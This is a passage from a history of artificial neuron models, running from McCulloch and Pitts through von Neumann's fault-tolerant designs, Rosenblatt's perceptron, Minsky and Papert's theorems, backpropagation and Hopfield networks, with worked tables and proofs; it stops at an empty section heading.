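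The equivalence theorems made this worse for physiologists. Eccles spent more than twenty years finding out how inhibition works, but McCulloch and Pitts had proved in advance that the answer would not affect their theory, except in timing. They did recommend experiments on timing, but Lloyd and Eccles were already doing those for their own reasons.

The theory's lack of predictions does not fully answer Lettvin's complaint about a failure of imagination. A theory can suggest experiments without predicting their results, and the obscure notation may have kept physiologists from seeing any that this one suggested. But McCulloch and Pitts understood the notation, had access to a laboratory and believed in the theory, and Piccinini finds that even they made no direct use of it in their later experiments.

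## Machines with fixed wiring: computer design and unreliable parts

Physiologists made little use of the 1943 neuron, but within two years John von Neumann was designing a computer with it. In 1944 he began advising the University of Pennsylvania engineers who were building ENIAC, an electronic calculator, and planning its successor, EDVAC. The new machine would keep its program in the same memory as its data. His *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) describes EDVAC as a net of idealised neurons and cites only one publication, the 1943 paper.

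### Neurons as computer parts

Von Neumann's machine consists of two-state elements. He drew each one as a circle, with lines for its connections and marks to distinguish excitation from inhibition. An element responds after a fixed delay and follows the rule of absolute inhibition that McCulloch and Pitts (1943) had assumed. Most elements need one excitatory pulse to respond, but he also used thresholds of 2 and 3. He remarked that relays or vacuum tubes could imitate such neurons, so he could work out the machine's logic before anyone settled its electronics. He borrowed the neurons and the idea of drawing them, but did not use the formulas in Carnap's notation.

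Some assumptions that were doubtful for nerve cells became design requirements for computers. Nobody had found a clock that synchronizes all the neurons in a brain, but a computer can have one, and von Neumann provided for one in his design.

His adder takes in two binary numbers one digit at a time, lowest digit first. At each step it has to combine three things: a digit of x, a digit of y, and the carry from the step before. The sum digit is 1 if one or all three of these are 1, and there is a new carry if at least two are. Six neurons that obey the 1943 rule can do this:

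- Carry has h = 2 and receives one synapse each from x, y and itself.
- Any has h = 1 and receives one synapse each from x, y and Carry.
- All has h = 3 and receives the same three synapses as Any.
- One has h = 1. Any excites it and Carry inhibits it, so it fires if exactly one of the three was active.
- Hold has h = 1 and repeats All one step later.
- Sum has h = 1 and fires if One or Hold has fired.

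To add 3 and 3, which are both 11 in binary, x and y each fire at steps 0 and 1.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
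| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer comes out three steps after the digits go in. At steps 3, 4 and 5, Sum outputs 0, 1 and 1, lowest digit first, which is 110 in binary, or 6. The same six neurons can add numbers of any length, because Carry's synapse on itself can pass a carry through any number of digits.

A computer's memory also has to be erasable. In his 1952 lectures von Neumann described a net that remembers whether input *a* or input *b* fired last. He used only parts with at most two inputs, so the loop contained two of them and a signal took two steps to go round it. As a result, the net keeps one memory for even steps and a separate one for odd steps. A single neuron of the 1943 kind avoids this with a threshold of h = 1, one excitatory synapse from *a*, one from itself, and an inhibitory synapse from *b* that overrides the other two and stops the loop at once.

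### Shannon's switches

Claude Shannon had shown how to design circuits with logic before either of these documents. In his master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which he published as a paper in 1938, he applied Boolean algebra to relays and switches. Current passes through two switches in series only if both are closed, and through two in parallel if either is closed. A circuit therefore corresponds to a formula, which an engineer can simplify to use fewer switches. The thesis also includes a relay circuit for adding binary numbers.

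Shannon's basic algebra of switching circuits has no thresholds or delays, and current can flow through a closed switch in either direction. A McCulloch-Pitts neuron has a threshold, carries signals in one direction, and always takes one time step to respond. The fixed delay suited EDVAC, in which pulses followed one another along the same line and a correct pulse at the wrong moment would be an error.

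The 1943 paper influenced von Neumann, who cited it in 1945 and in 1952 credited Turing, McCulloch and Pitts with the idea of studying logic by means of automata. McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann had also taught the general theory of computing machines from the 1943 paper.

The broader claim that McCulloch and Pitts inspired the logic design of computers has much weaker support. ENIAC's engineers had finished its design before von Neumann first visited, and anyone who wanted an algebra of circuits could find one in Shannon's paper. Other designers read the EDVAC report, so the neuron model may have influenced them indirectly. But one very influential designer's description of a computer does not show that engineers needed the model to build one.

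### When neurons misfire

All these circuits depend on the assumption, which Kleene made explicit, that neurons never misfire. Real vacuum tubes failed often. Von Neumann therefore gave every component a small probability ε of giving the wrong output at any step, regardless of its inputs and what the other components were doing. He could assume that ε is at most ½, because a component that is wrong more often than that computes the opposite function with an error rate below ½.

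He began with the self-exciting neuron that stores one fact. If *p* is the probability that its state is correct, then one step later the probability is

**(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*)**

The second term covers the case in which a new mistake cancels an old one. At each step the distance between *p* and ½ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.005, a memory that starts out correct has a 68 per cent chance of being correct after 100 steps and barely more than 50 per cent after 500, which is a quarter of a second at half a millisecond per step. Von Neumann thought the real danger was that the output would become irrelevant to the input, not merely wrong now and then.

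Gács (1986) stated that in a machine with unreliable parts, information decays wherever it is held during a computation, so the machine must actively maintain it, which requires massive parallelism.

### Majority votes

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a net on the same data and take a vote. The voter is a neuron with h = 2 and one synapse from each copy. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the voter's output is wrong with probability

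**ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)**

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the probability that at least two copies are wrong. With ε = 0.005 and η = 0.05, a vote reduces the error from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Three such voters feeding another voter reduce it to about 0.54 per cent. The error can never fall below 0.5 per cent, because the last neuron itself fails that often. If ε is one sixth or more, voting does not help, and repeated votes move the error towards 50 per cent.

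This calculation applies only when the three inputs to a voter should agree. Elsewhere in a net the inputs often should differ, and then errors add up. Von Neumann found a construction that puts voters between the stages of any loop-free net, but it works only if ε is below 0.0073, and it roughly triples the number of components with each added stage. A calculation 160 stages deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

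### Bundles and restoring stages

His second remedy was to replace every line with a bundle of N lines that carry the same message. If at least 93 per cent of the lines are active, the bundle means "yes". If at most 7 per cent are active, it means "no", and anything in between counts as a malfunction. Because no single neuron produces the answer, the answer can be more reliable than any one neuron.

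To operate on two bundles, N components each take one line from the first and one from the second. This makes the message less clear, since an error on either input line can make a component's output wrong. A restoring stage then cleans up the result. In the simplest version, each line splits into three, a fixed but haphazard arrangement of wires shuffles the branches, and N voters each receive three of them. If a fraction α of the lines is active, about 3α² − 2α³ of the voters fire. If the voters make no new mistakes, successive stages raise 80 per cent to about 90, then 97, then 99.7, and lower 20 per cent to about 10, then 3, then 0.3.

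The shuffling matters because the three branches of one line are always in the same state. If they all went to the same voter, it would repeat that state, even if it was wrong. Von Neumann did not prove that a suitable arrangement of wires exists for every size of bundle, though he suggested one that he thought plausible.

For the detailed calculation, von Neumann used a component that fires unless both of its inputs are active, with two layers of these components in each restoring stage. The method then works only if ε, the probability that a component malfunctions, is below 0.0107. He chose ε = 0.005 and estimated the probability that an operation on bundles fails. The editor of a modern version of the lectures found a mistake in one of the printed formulas and recalculated the figures.

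| Lines in each bundle | Von Neumann's estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A slightly larger bundle makes up for these corrections, but the bundles themselves must be very large. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, that was meant to run for eight hours between errors. The tubes would perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in that time, and this reliability would require bundles of 14,000 lines. Since the method uses three components for every line in a bundle, the 2,500 tubes would become 105 million. He called this impractical for the technology of the time.

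He made the same estimate for the human nervous system, assuming 10¹³ working parts that each act ten times a second and allowing one serious error in 10,000 years. Each bundle would need 20,000 to 30,000 lines. He thought this was not unreasonable for a brain, at least in size.

### Drink, ether and shifting thresholds

According to McCulloch, von Neumann was unhappy with these results, which required far too many neurons and better ones than he could expect in a brain, and asked McCulloch to take up the problem. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch reported that von Neumann also used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk.

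Von Neumann's bundles don't help against alcohol, because it affects all the neurons together and his calculation assumes independent errors. McCulloch looked instead for nets whose output stays the same when every threshold rises or falls by the same amount, even though the individual neurons then compute different functions. He called such nets logically stable.

An ordinary "and" neuron lacks this stability. With one synapse from each of two inputs and a threshold of h = 2, it becomes an "or" neuron if the threshold drops to 1. The following net uses relative inhibition and a line that is always active to compute "A and B", and it still does so after the drop in threshold.

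- P receives three excitatory synapses from the active line, two inhibitory ones from A and one from B.
- Q receives three excitatory synapses from the active line, one inhibitory one from A and two from B.
- The output neuron R receives two excitatory synapses from the active line and one inhibitory one each from P and Q.

| A | B | P, Q when h = 2 | R when h = 2 | P, Q when h = 1 | R when h = 1 |
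|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

When the thresholds drop, P and Q fire more often and so inhibit R more often. R also becomes easier to fire, and the two changes cancel. At a threshold of 3, R never fires, and at 0 it always does. McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues called the limits of this kind of stability coma and convulsion in *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions*.

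A designer could instead give a single "and" neuron more synapses. With ten from each input, the neuron works at any threshold from 11 to 20. But if every connection in the three-neuron net also has ten times as many synapses, the net works at any threshold from 1 to 20. The net's threshold could triple from 6 to 18 without causing errors, while the single neuron's threshold could not double.

In *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise*, McCulloch estimated from old experiments that ether raises the thresholds of neurons in the cortex and spinal cord by about 200 per cent, yet an anaesthetised patient keeps breathing. He took the respiratory mechanism to be a logically stable net, but he did not show how it is wired. Steady breathing could have other causes, such as feedback from carbon dioxide in the blood.

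His student Manuel Blum solved the problem of common shifts for neurons with any number of inputs. In Blum's nets, some inputs must be able to block signals from others before those signals reach the cell, so thresholds and synapse counts alone are not enough. McCulloch's group had found signs of such blocking in the spinal cord.

Stability against a common shift gives little protection when thresholds vary independently. Suppose the four patterns of two inputs are equally likely, and each neuron's threshold shifts with probability *p*, making the neuron respond wrongly to one pattern. A single neuron then errs with probability *p*/4. McCulloch and colleagues found that the best logically stable nets of three neurons err with probability *p*(1 − *p*)/4, and the best unstable ones with probability *p*²/4. If *p* is 0.1, these error rates are 2.5, 2.25 and 0.25 per cent. The stable net makes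 no errors if *p* is 1, because every threshold has then shifted.

### Fewer neurons, more connections

McCulloch blamed much of von Neumann's difficulty on neurons with only two inputs. With more inputs, a designer can arrange for neurons to err on different occasions. Suppose three neurons each make two synapses on an output neuron. When the answer is "yes", all three fire, and when it is "no", at most one fires by mistake. The output neuron then has either 6 active synapses or at most 2, so it makes no errors at any threshold from 3 to 6.

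Blum and Eugene Prange calculated that in a net with 100 neurons in the first layer and 100 inputs to each, a first-layer neuron can either fire or not fire in response to about 90 per cent of its input patterns without affecting the result. For the output neuron, the figure is 98 per cent.

These nets solve an easier problem than von Neumann's. A shifting threshold causes mistakes only for certain inputs, and the designer knows which ones. McCulloch and his colleagues admitted that if neurons misfire regardless of their inputs, as von Neumann had assumed, their early nets gain nothing from extra layers. McCulloch thought his own assumption was more realistic, but he pointed out that neurons die and that diseased ones may fire by themselves.

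Another collaborator, Leo Verbeek, showed that extra connections help even then. By McCulloch's account, von Neumann needed three layers of 5,000 neurons each to limit errors to one in a million operations when each neuron misfired with probability ε = 0.005, though von Neumann's own table gives four in a million. Verbeek needed a single layer of ten neurons, each connected to every line in the bundles. With all those inputs, a few bad lines do not change a neuron's output, so nearly all its errors come from its own misfiring. The chance that four or more of the ten neurons misfire at once is about one in eight million.

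That saving depends on a neuron with twenty inputs being as reliable as a neuron with two. In *Computation in the Presence of Noise*, Cowan and Winograd stated this condition for their more efficient method, which used a code to spread each computation over many neurons. If components make more errors as they become more complex, the machine can stay reliable only by doing less useful work for its size. McCulloch argued that the neurons with the most connections are also the largest and steadiest, an anatomical claim that cannot be settled mathematically.

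The coded nets also conflict with McCulloch's original idea of the neuron. In 1943 each impulse stood for a proposition, but in these nets a neuron has different functions at different moments. McCulloch wrote that asking for the function of one neuron would be like asking for the function of the third letter in English words.

### What a working computer proves

A computer designed with idealised neurons shows that the logic is sound and that engineers can build parts which obey the firing rule closely enough, but not whether nerve cells obey it. Engineers choose parts that fit the model, supply a clock and replace whatever fails. The machine would work just as well if every assumption about living neurons were false. Von Neumann wrote that his "neuron" might equally well have been called an electrical relay.

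He also listed ways nervous systems seemed to differ from his nets. Nerve fibres often signal the strength of a stimulus by how frequently they fire, and chemical processes alternate with impulses. A signal may cross only about ten synapses from a sense organ to a muscle, far fewer steps than a computer needs for a comparable task. He warned readers to take even plausible explanations of nervous action with "a very large grain of salt".

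A part that resembles a neuron may also be a poor choice for a computer. In the same MIT progress report as Cowan and Winograd's note, Michael Arbib gave an upper limit on the number of functions that one linear threshold unit can compute. For six inputs, the limit is about 9.6 billion out of 18 billion billion possible functions, and the share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. He advised computer designers not to imitate the nervous system too closely when choosing basic components.

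Only evidence from brains can show how they cope with unreliable parts. McCulloch expected that at his age he had lost at least a tenth of his Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum, and he could still touch his nose. If that estimate was right, his movements did not depend on a net like the adder, which gives wrong sums if it loses any one of six neurons. The estimate does not show whether the brain uses bundles, stable nets, codes or something that none of these people had thought of.

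## Machines that learn: the perceptron and later networks

The designer of any of these circuits has to know what it should compute before choosing its connections. That is easy enough for adding binary numbers, but nobody can write down a formula for telling a handwritten E from an X. From 1949 on, several researchers looked for ways to make a network's connections change with experience, which the 1943 paper's fifth assumption had ruled out.

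### Hebb, SNARC, and Farley and Clark

The best-known learning rule comes from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at firing that cell. McCulloch and Pitts had replaced similar alterable synapses with loops. In Hebb's theory, loops hold a memory only until the synapses have changed.

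Hebb expected cells that were often active together to link up into "cell assemblies", so that activity in some of them would set off the rest. He gave no equations, and his rule only strengthens connections, so something else has to stop them from growing without limit. According to Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), researchers at IBM got inconclusive results when they simulated the theory, but these were weak evidence for or against it because the researchers had to supply many missing details.

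Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student at Princeton, built a learning machine called SNARC with Dean Edmonds in 1951. It imitated rats learning a maze. Minsky described it to Jeremy Bernstein for a 1981 profile in *The New Yorker*. It had about 300 vacuum tubes and forty control knobs, whose positions served as its memory. As it learned, motor-driven clutches turned the knobs to make connections involved in a success more likely to pass on a signal. Much of the wiring was random. Minsky recalled that with so many tubes something was usually broken, but that a dead component made little difference.

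Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used a digital computer instead. In 1954 they reported a simulated network with random connections, which they strengthened or weakened according to whether the output had moved in the desired direction. Their networks had at most 128 units and learned to tell simple patterns apart. A trained network still worked after losing about a tenth of its units. Rosenblatt called this the first successful simulation of learning in a randomly connected network, and he acknowledged that their later explanation of how such a network handles new patterns was essentially the same as his own. (Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* also credits their 1954 paper with what appears to be the first use of that term, but W. Ross Ashby had put "self-organizing dynamic system" in a title in 1947.)

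### Rosenblatt's objections to wiring diagrams

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, complained in *The Perceptron* (1958) of the many brain models that were simply "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms". His examples included McCulloch and Pitts, Kleene, Minsky and Rashevsky. Rashevsky doesn't belong on the list, since the 1938 book that Rosenblatt cited used differential equations.

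In 1962 he gave five reasons why this approach had explained so little about brains:

- It needs a full account of how an organism responds to its inputs, and nobody had one for any species.
- The resulting nets often need more neurons than the animal has, and connections so precise that one mistake can stop the whole net from working.
- A wiring diagram gives no general laws, because a great many different diagrams do the same job.
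- Analysing the finished net reveals little that the designer did not put into it.
- Nobody could trace connections in nervous tissue well enough to check a diagram.

The last objection was sound at the time, but the improvement in microscopy that Rosenblatt thought "highly improbable" has since happened. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connections of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons. The complaint that a net contains no surprises is a little too strong, since the late warmth in the net for the heat illusion is a counterexample.

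Rosenblatt accepted the 1943 neuron and called his own units its direct descendants, but he wanted to replace the fixed wiring diagram. He proposed to state rules for connecting units partly at random, use probability theory to work out how a typical network of that kind behaves, and then train the network. He thought symbolic logic was poorly suited to this approach because it describes one exact network at a time.

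### The layered perceptron

Rosenblatt used the word "perceptron" for a whole family of networks. He insisted that a perceptron was a brain model and "not an invention for pattern recognition". The type he analysed most thoroughly, the elementary perceptron, has three layers:

- Sensory units, or S-units, form an artificial retina. Each is on or off.
- Association units, or A-units, each receive a few connections from S-units, usually chosen at random. An excitatory connection adds 1 to the unit's sum and an inhibitory one subtracts 1. The unit fires if the sum reaches its threshold. These connections never change.
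- A single response unit, or R-unit, receives a connection from every A-unit. Its output is +1 if the weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Only these connections learn.

An association unit (A-unit) is a McCulloch-Pitts neuron with relative instead of absolute inhibition. The 1958 perceptron had feedback from the response units (R-units), and experience changed a "value" belonging to each A-unit. In the simplest version, this value grew whenever the unit was active, whether or not the response was correct. Rosenblatt also described a version with reward and punishment, in which an active unit could lose value.

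The main test task shows how the random connections can help. The retina is a 20-by-20 grid of points that wraps round at the edges. The stimuli are 20 horizontal bars, each four rows thick, and 20 vertical bars, each four columns thick. Of the A-unit designs Rosenblatt compared for this task, the best had three excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of 2.

Each bar covers a fifth of the retina, so a random A-unit of this design has about an 8.5 per cent chance of responding to a given bar. Learning depends on which other bars excite the same units, because changing those units' connections affects the response to those bars too.

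| Second bar | Share of the units excited by a horizontal bar that it also excites |
|---|---|
| Horizontal, one row away | 57% |
| Horizontal, two rows away | 29% |
| Horizontal, three rows away | 11% |
| Horizontal, four or more rows away | 0% |
| Any vertical bar | 8.5% |

If the perceptron learns to respond +1 to one horizontal bar, much of the change carries over to the nearest horizontal bars and much less to any vertical bar. After training on bars all over the retina, the changes learned for nearby horizontal bars reinforce one another. This happens because the bars overlap, not because they have the same shape, so a horizontal bar on the other side of the retina gains nothing from the first bar, while even a vertical bar gains something.

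A perceptron with enough A-units can learn any classification. Rosenblatt proved this by giving every possible pattern except the blank retina its own A-unit. Each of these units works like a detector in Kleene's nets without loops. Rosenblatt called the solution uneconomical. A retina of 400 points has about 10¹²⁰ patterns and would need about as many A-units.

A practical perceptron has far fewer A-units, each responding to many stimuli. Rosenblatt proved that if a perceptron has fewer A-units than stimuli, there is at least one way of dividing the stimuli into two classes that it cannot learn.

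### Experiments with bars and letters

The most useful training method was error correction, which changes connections only when the response is wrong. The connections from all the active A-units then change by the same amount, in the direction that would correct the response.

Rosenblatt's colleague Carl Kesler simulated ten perceptrons learning to tell horizontal from vertical bars in this way, and all ten were perfect within 300 presentations. He also trained the same ten networks with a weaker method, in which an error changed the connections in a random direction. Only two became perfect before he stopped at 2,000 presentations. Using the direction of the error evidently makes learning much faster, although Rosenblatt had proved that the random method would also succeed eventually.

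In other experiments the trainer imposed the desired response every time, regardless of what the perceptron would have done. The results depended on how often each stimulus appeared. When horizontal bars were four times as common as vertical ones, training made the simplest system's response to vertical bars worse. But the method could tolerate mistakes by the trainer. The Mark I, a perceptron built in hardware with 400 photocells, learned to distinguish E from X with complete accuracy even though the trainer gave the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. The correct lessons outnumbered the wrong ones, so on balance the connections still changed in the right direction.

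Visual noise had a less consistent effect. Two perceptrons with 240 A-units each learned E and X perfectly without noise. With random points added, one still scored perfectly and the other fell to about 75 per cent.

Rosenblatt simulated a very large perceptron that had no teacher and always strengthened whatever response it had just given. In every run it put ten neighbouring horizontal bars and ten neighbouring vertical bars into one class and the remaining twenty into the other. Its classes reflected similarity of position, whereas a person would sort the bars by direction.

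Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported that a small perceptron could learn from a few examples to identify simple, compact and well-defined objects, sometimes with other objects present. Much of what appears in an ordinary photograph does not fit that description.

Rosenblatt acknowledged the perceptron's limits. A perceptron that had learned to tell circles from triangles in the upper half of the retina would have to learn again for the lower half. It could learn to name the colour of an object on the left, but it generally could not learn to "name the object left of the square", because the answer depends on a relation between two objects. Rosenblatt also noted that to sum a million decimal digits, a three-layer perceptron would have to represent each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, while a machine that takes one digit at a time and keeps a running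 total needs only about 10⁸ states. Von Neumann's adder can likewise be small because it has a loop that stores the carry.

### The single trained unit

Today, "perceptron" usually means a single linear threshold unit with learned weights, which corresponds to the R-unit and its incoming connections in Rosenblatt's network. The modern version omits the retina and the random A-units, and its inputs can be any numbers that describe an example.

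| | McCulloch-Pitts neuron | Perceptron in the modern sense |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Impulses, 0 or 1 | Any numbers |
| Weights | Synapse counts, which are positive whole numbers and fixed | Any numbers, positive or negative, and learned |
| Inhibition | One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing | A negative weight lowers the sum, and strong excitation can outvote it |
| Threshold | A fixed, positive whole number | Learned, usually as a "bias" added to the sum |
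| Time | The output comes one time step after the input | No time step; the output is a function of the present input |
| Learning | None | The weights change after each error |
| What the designer must know beforehand | The function that the neuron should compute | The correct answers for a set of examples, and inputs that allow some set of weights to produce them |

The bias lets a perceptron with one input compute "not", which the 1943 neuron cannot do. With a bias of 1 and a weight of −1, the perceptron fires only when its input is 0.

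A learned weight can change sign during training, but physiologists did not know of any synapse that did this. Rosenblatt proposed replacing each A-unit with two units that have the same inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory. Training then strengthens the output of one or the other, and the R-unit receives the same total as before. This doubles the number of A-units but keeps Eccles's rule that a neuron either excites or inhibits at all its synapses.

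### Learning "x₁ and not x₂"

A designer has to choose the synapses of the "and-not" block in a McCulloch-Pitts net, but a perceptron can learn an equivalent from the four possible combinations of inputs and the correct output for each.

Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the bias b, all 0 at the start. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0. If it is silent when it should fire, add x₁ to w₁, x₂ to w₂ and 1 to b. If it fires when it should be silent, subtract the same amounts. The cases come in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, again and again. The unit makes six errors:

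| Round | Case | Sum | Error | w₁ after | w₂ after | b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | silent, should fire | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | fires, should be silent | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | silent, should fire | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | fires, should be silent | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | silent, should fire | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | 00 | 1 | fires, should be silent | 1 | −2 | 0 |

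After the sixth correction, the sums for the four cases are 0, −2, 1 and −1. Only the third is above 0, so every answer is right and the corrections stop.

The weight of −2 acts as a veto because the only excitation available is 1. The learning rule made this weight negative because the unit twice fired wrongly when x₂ was active; no one had specified that x₂ should be inhibitory. The weight is larger in magnitude than necessary, since weights of 1 and −1 with no bias would do. The rule stops at the first solution it reaches, even if a simpler one exists.

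An added excitatory input could outweigh this negative weight, as it could any other. The unit would then need more training before the inhibitory input would again always prevent it from firing.

### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt proved that error correction in an elementary perceptron will find a solution, if one exists, after a finite number of corrections. A solution is a set of weights on the connections to the R-unit that gives the right answer for every stimulus. The result holds for any starting weights and any order of stimuli, as long as each stimulus keeps coming back. His first published proof was not rigorous, and several colleagues helped to repair it.

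In 1962 Albert Novikoff published a shorter proof that also gives a limit on the number of corrections when the weights start at 0. The bias counts as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. Suppose that some list of weights *u* separates the examples, scaled so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) is 1. Let γ be the smallest distance by which *u* puts any example on the correct side of 0, and let R be the length of the longest input.

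1. Each correction moves the current weights at least γ further in the direction of *u*. After *k* corrections they have moved at least *k*γ in that direction.
2. Each correction happens when the sum is on the wrong side of 0, or exactly 0. For that reason it adds at most R² to the squared length of the weights, so after *k* corrections their length is at most R√*k*.
3. The weights cannot reach further in one direction than their whole length. Therefore *k*γ ≤ R√*k*, and so

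***k* ≤ R²/γ²**

In the example, the longest input is (1, 1) with the extra 1, so R² = 3. The best separating weights are 2 and −2, with a bias of −1. Scaled together to length 1, they give γ = 1/3. The limit is therefore 27 corrections, and the unit needed six.

The theorem applies only when some set of weights solves the problem, and no weights solve exclusive-or. When the same unit is trained on exclusive-or from the same starting point, it ends its second round with w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0 and b = 1. In the third round it gets all four cases wrong and ends with the same values, so it repeats those four mistakes in every later round. The theorem also covers only the training examples, so a unit that learns all of them can still get a new one wrong.

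### What Minsky and Papert proved

A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, but Rosenblatt's three-layer perceptron can, because one A-unit can detect "x₁ and x₂" and the R-unit can give it a negative weight. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is reputed to have shown that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or. Rosenblatt had already noted the limit of single units in 1962, when he wrote that a network with no A-units cannot solve every classification and left the proof to the reader.

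Minsky and Papert added a theory of how many points on the retina the A-units must be connected to. They allowed each A-unit to compute any function of its connected points, but limited the number of those points. They proved that a perceptron can decide whether the number of active points is odd only if at least one A-unit is connected to every point on the retina. Exclusive-or is the smallest case, with two points. On a retina of 400 points, a perceptron whose A-units are each connected to at most 399 points fails at this task, however many A-units it has and however long it trains.

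They proved a similar result for deciding whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Some A-unit must take input from a number of points that grows at least as fast as the square root of the size of the retina. A related argument, for A-units that each take input from only a small region, is easy to follow.

Suppose a figure has three long parallel lines. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one, and another stroke does the same at the right end. The figure is connected if the two strokes go to different lines and disconnected if they go to the same one. No A-unit receives input from both ends, so the sum at the R-unit consists of a part that depends on the left stroke, a part that depends on the right stroke, and a constant. Each stroke position occurs once at each end in the two connected figures, and also in the two disconnected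 ones, so the sums for each pair add up to the same total. The perceptron therefore cannot put both connected figures above the threshold and both disconnected ones below it.

These theorems apply to networks with one layer of learned weights. They do not limit a loop-free net of McCulloch-Pitts neurons, which can have as many layers as it needs. Minsky and Papert knew this. They doubted that the good features of the simple perceptron would carry over to more layers, but they presented this doubt as an intuitive judgement for others to test and did not prove it. The difficulty in 1969 was that nobody had a good method for training the earlier layers.

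### Why later units became smooth

Rosenblatt had tried to train the connections between the retina and the A-units. A chapter of his 1962 book describes a "back-propagating error correction procedure", in which errors at the R-units also lead to changes in these connections. An R-unit's error is easy to determine because the teacher supplies the correct response, but nobody knows what an A-unit should have done, so Rosenblatt's rule assigned errors to A-units probabilistically. If an active A-unit was pushing an R-unit toward the wrong response, the rule had a certain probability of marking it to be switched off. The rule used other probabilities to mark inactive units to be switched on.

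He proved that an element of chance was sometimes necessary. If two A-units have the same inputs and all the weights start equal, any deterministic rule that uses only local information will change both units in the same way, so they will stay identical. In simulations with the bars, the procedure helped small perceptrons most when each A-unit had many connections to choose from. Learning became unstable when the procedure changed the early connections too readily.

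All-or-none units make the problem harder. Suppose a unit fires above 0 and its sum is 0.3. Raising the sum to 0.4 changes nothing in the output, so a small change to a weight gives no hint of whether a larger one would help. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used a smooth curve instead in their 1986 paper *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*. Their unit's output is

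**1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)**

where *s* is the sum. The same increase from 0.3 to 0.4 now raises the output from 0.574 to 0.599. Calculus can then give the effect of every weight in every layer on the final error, and training changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Random starting weights are enough to make the units differ, so the rule itself no longer needs chance. The price was the all-or-none law.

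Many later networks restored part of the threshold. A rectified linear unit outputs 0 when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive, much as in Householder's networks of 1941. Its slope stays constant for large positive sums, while the slope of the smooth curve approaches zero. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton reported that an image network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with smooth, S-shaped units. Language models now often use smoothed versions of the rectified unit. All these units still use a weighted sum, but they lack the 1943 neuron's veto, common delay and single impulse.

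### Hopfield's binary units

John Hopfield took a different approach in his 1982 paper, *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*. He kept units with two states and a threshold, and cited McCulloch and Pitts for them. His network is full of loops because every unit can connect to every other, and the weight between two units is the same in both directions.

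Hopfield dropped the common clock, which affects whether a network settles. For example, two units might excite each other with a weight of 1 and fire when the sum is above ½. If one starts active and the other silent, and both change in step, they swap states forever, like a ring of two McCulloch-Pitts neurons. If they change one at a time, either the silent unit switches on or the active one switches off, and the pair settles with both on or both off. Hopfield proved that a network of any size always settles if the weights between units are equal in both directions and the units change at separate moments, because a quantity he called energy can only go down.

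The states in which the network settles can serve as memories. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the weight between any two units that should be in the same state and subtracts 1 from the weight between any two that should differ. With four units and the single pattern 1100, the first two units excite each other, the last two excite each other, and each pair inhibits the other. If the network starts at 1000 and the second unit changes first, it completes the pattern and stays there. It would also stay at 0011, the opposite pattern, even though only 1100 was stored.

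Hopfield found that recall became unreliable once the number of stored patterns exceeded about 15 per cent of the number of units. He calculated the weights directly from the patterns, without trial and error, so his network stands somewhere between a designed net and a trained one.

### Binary and spiking networks now

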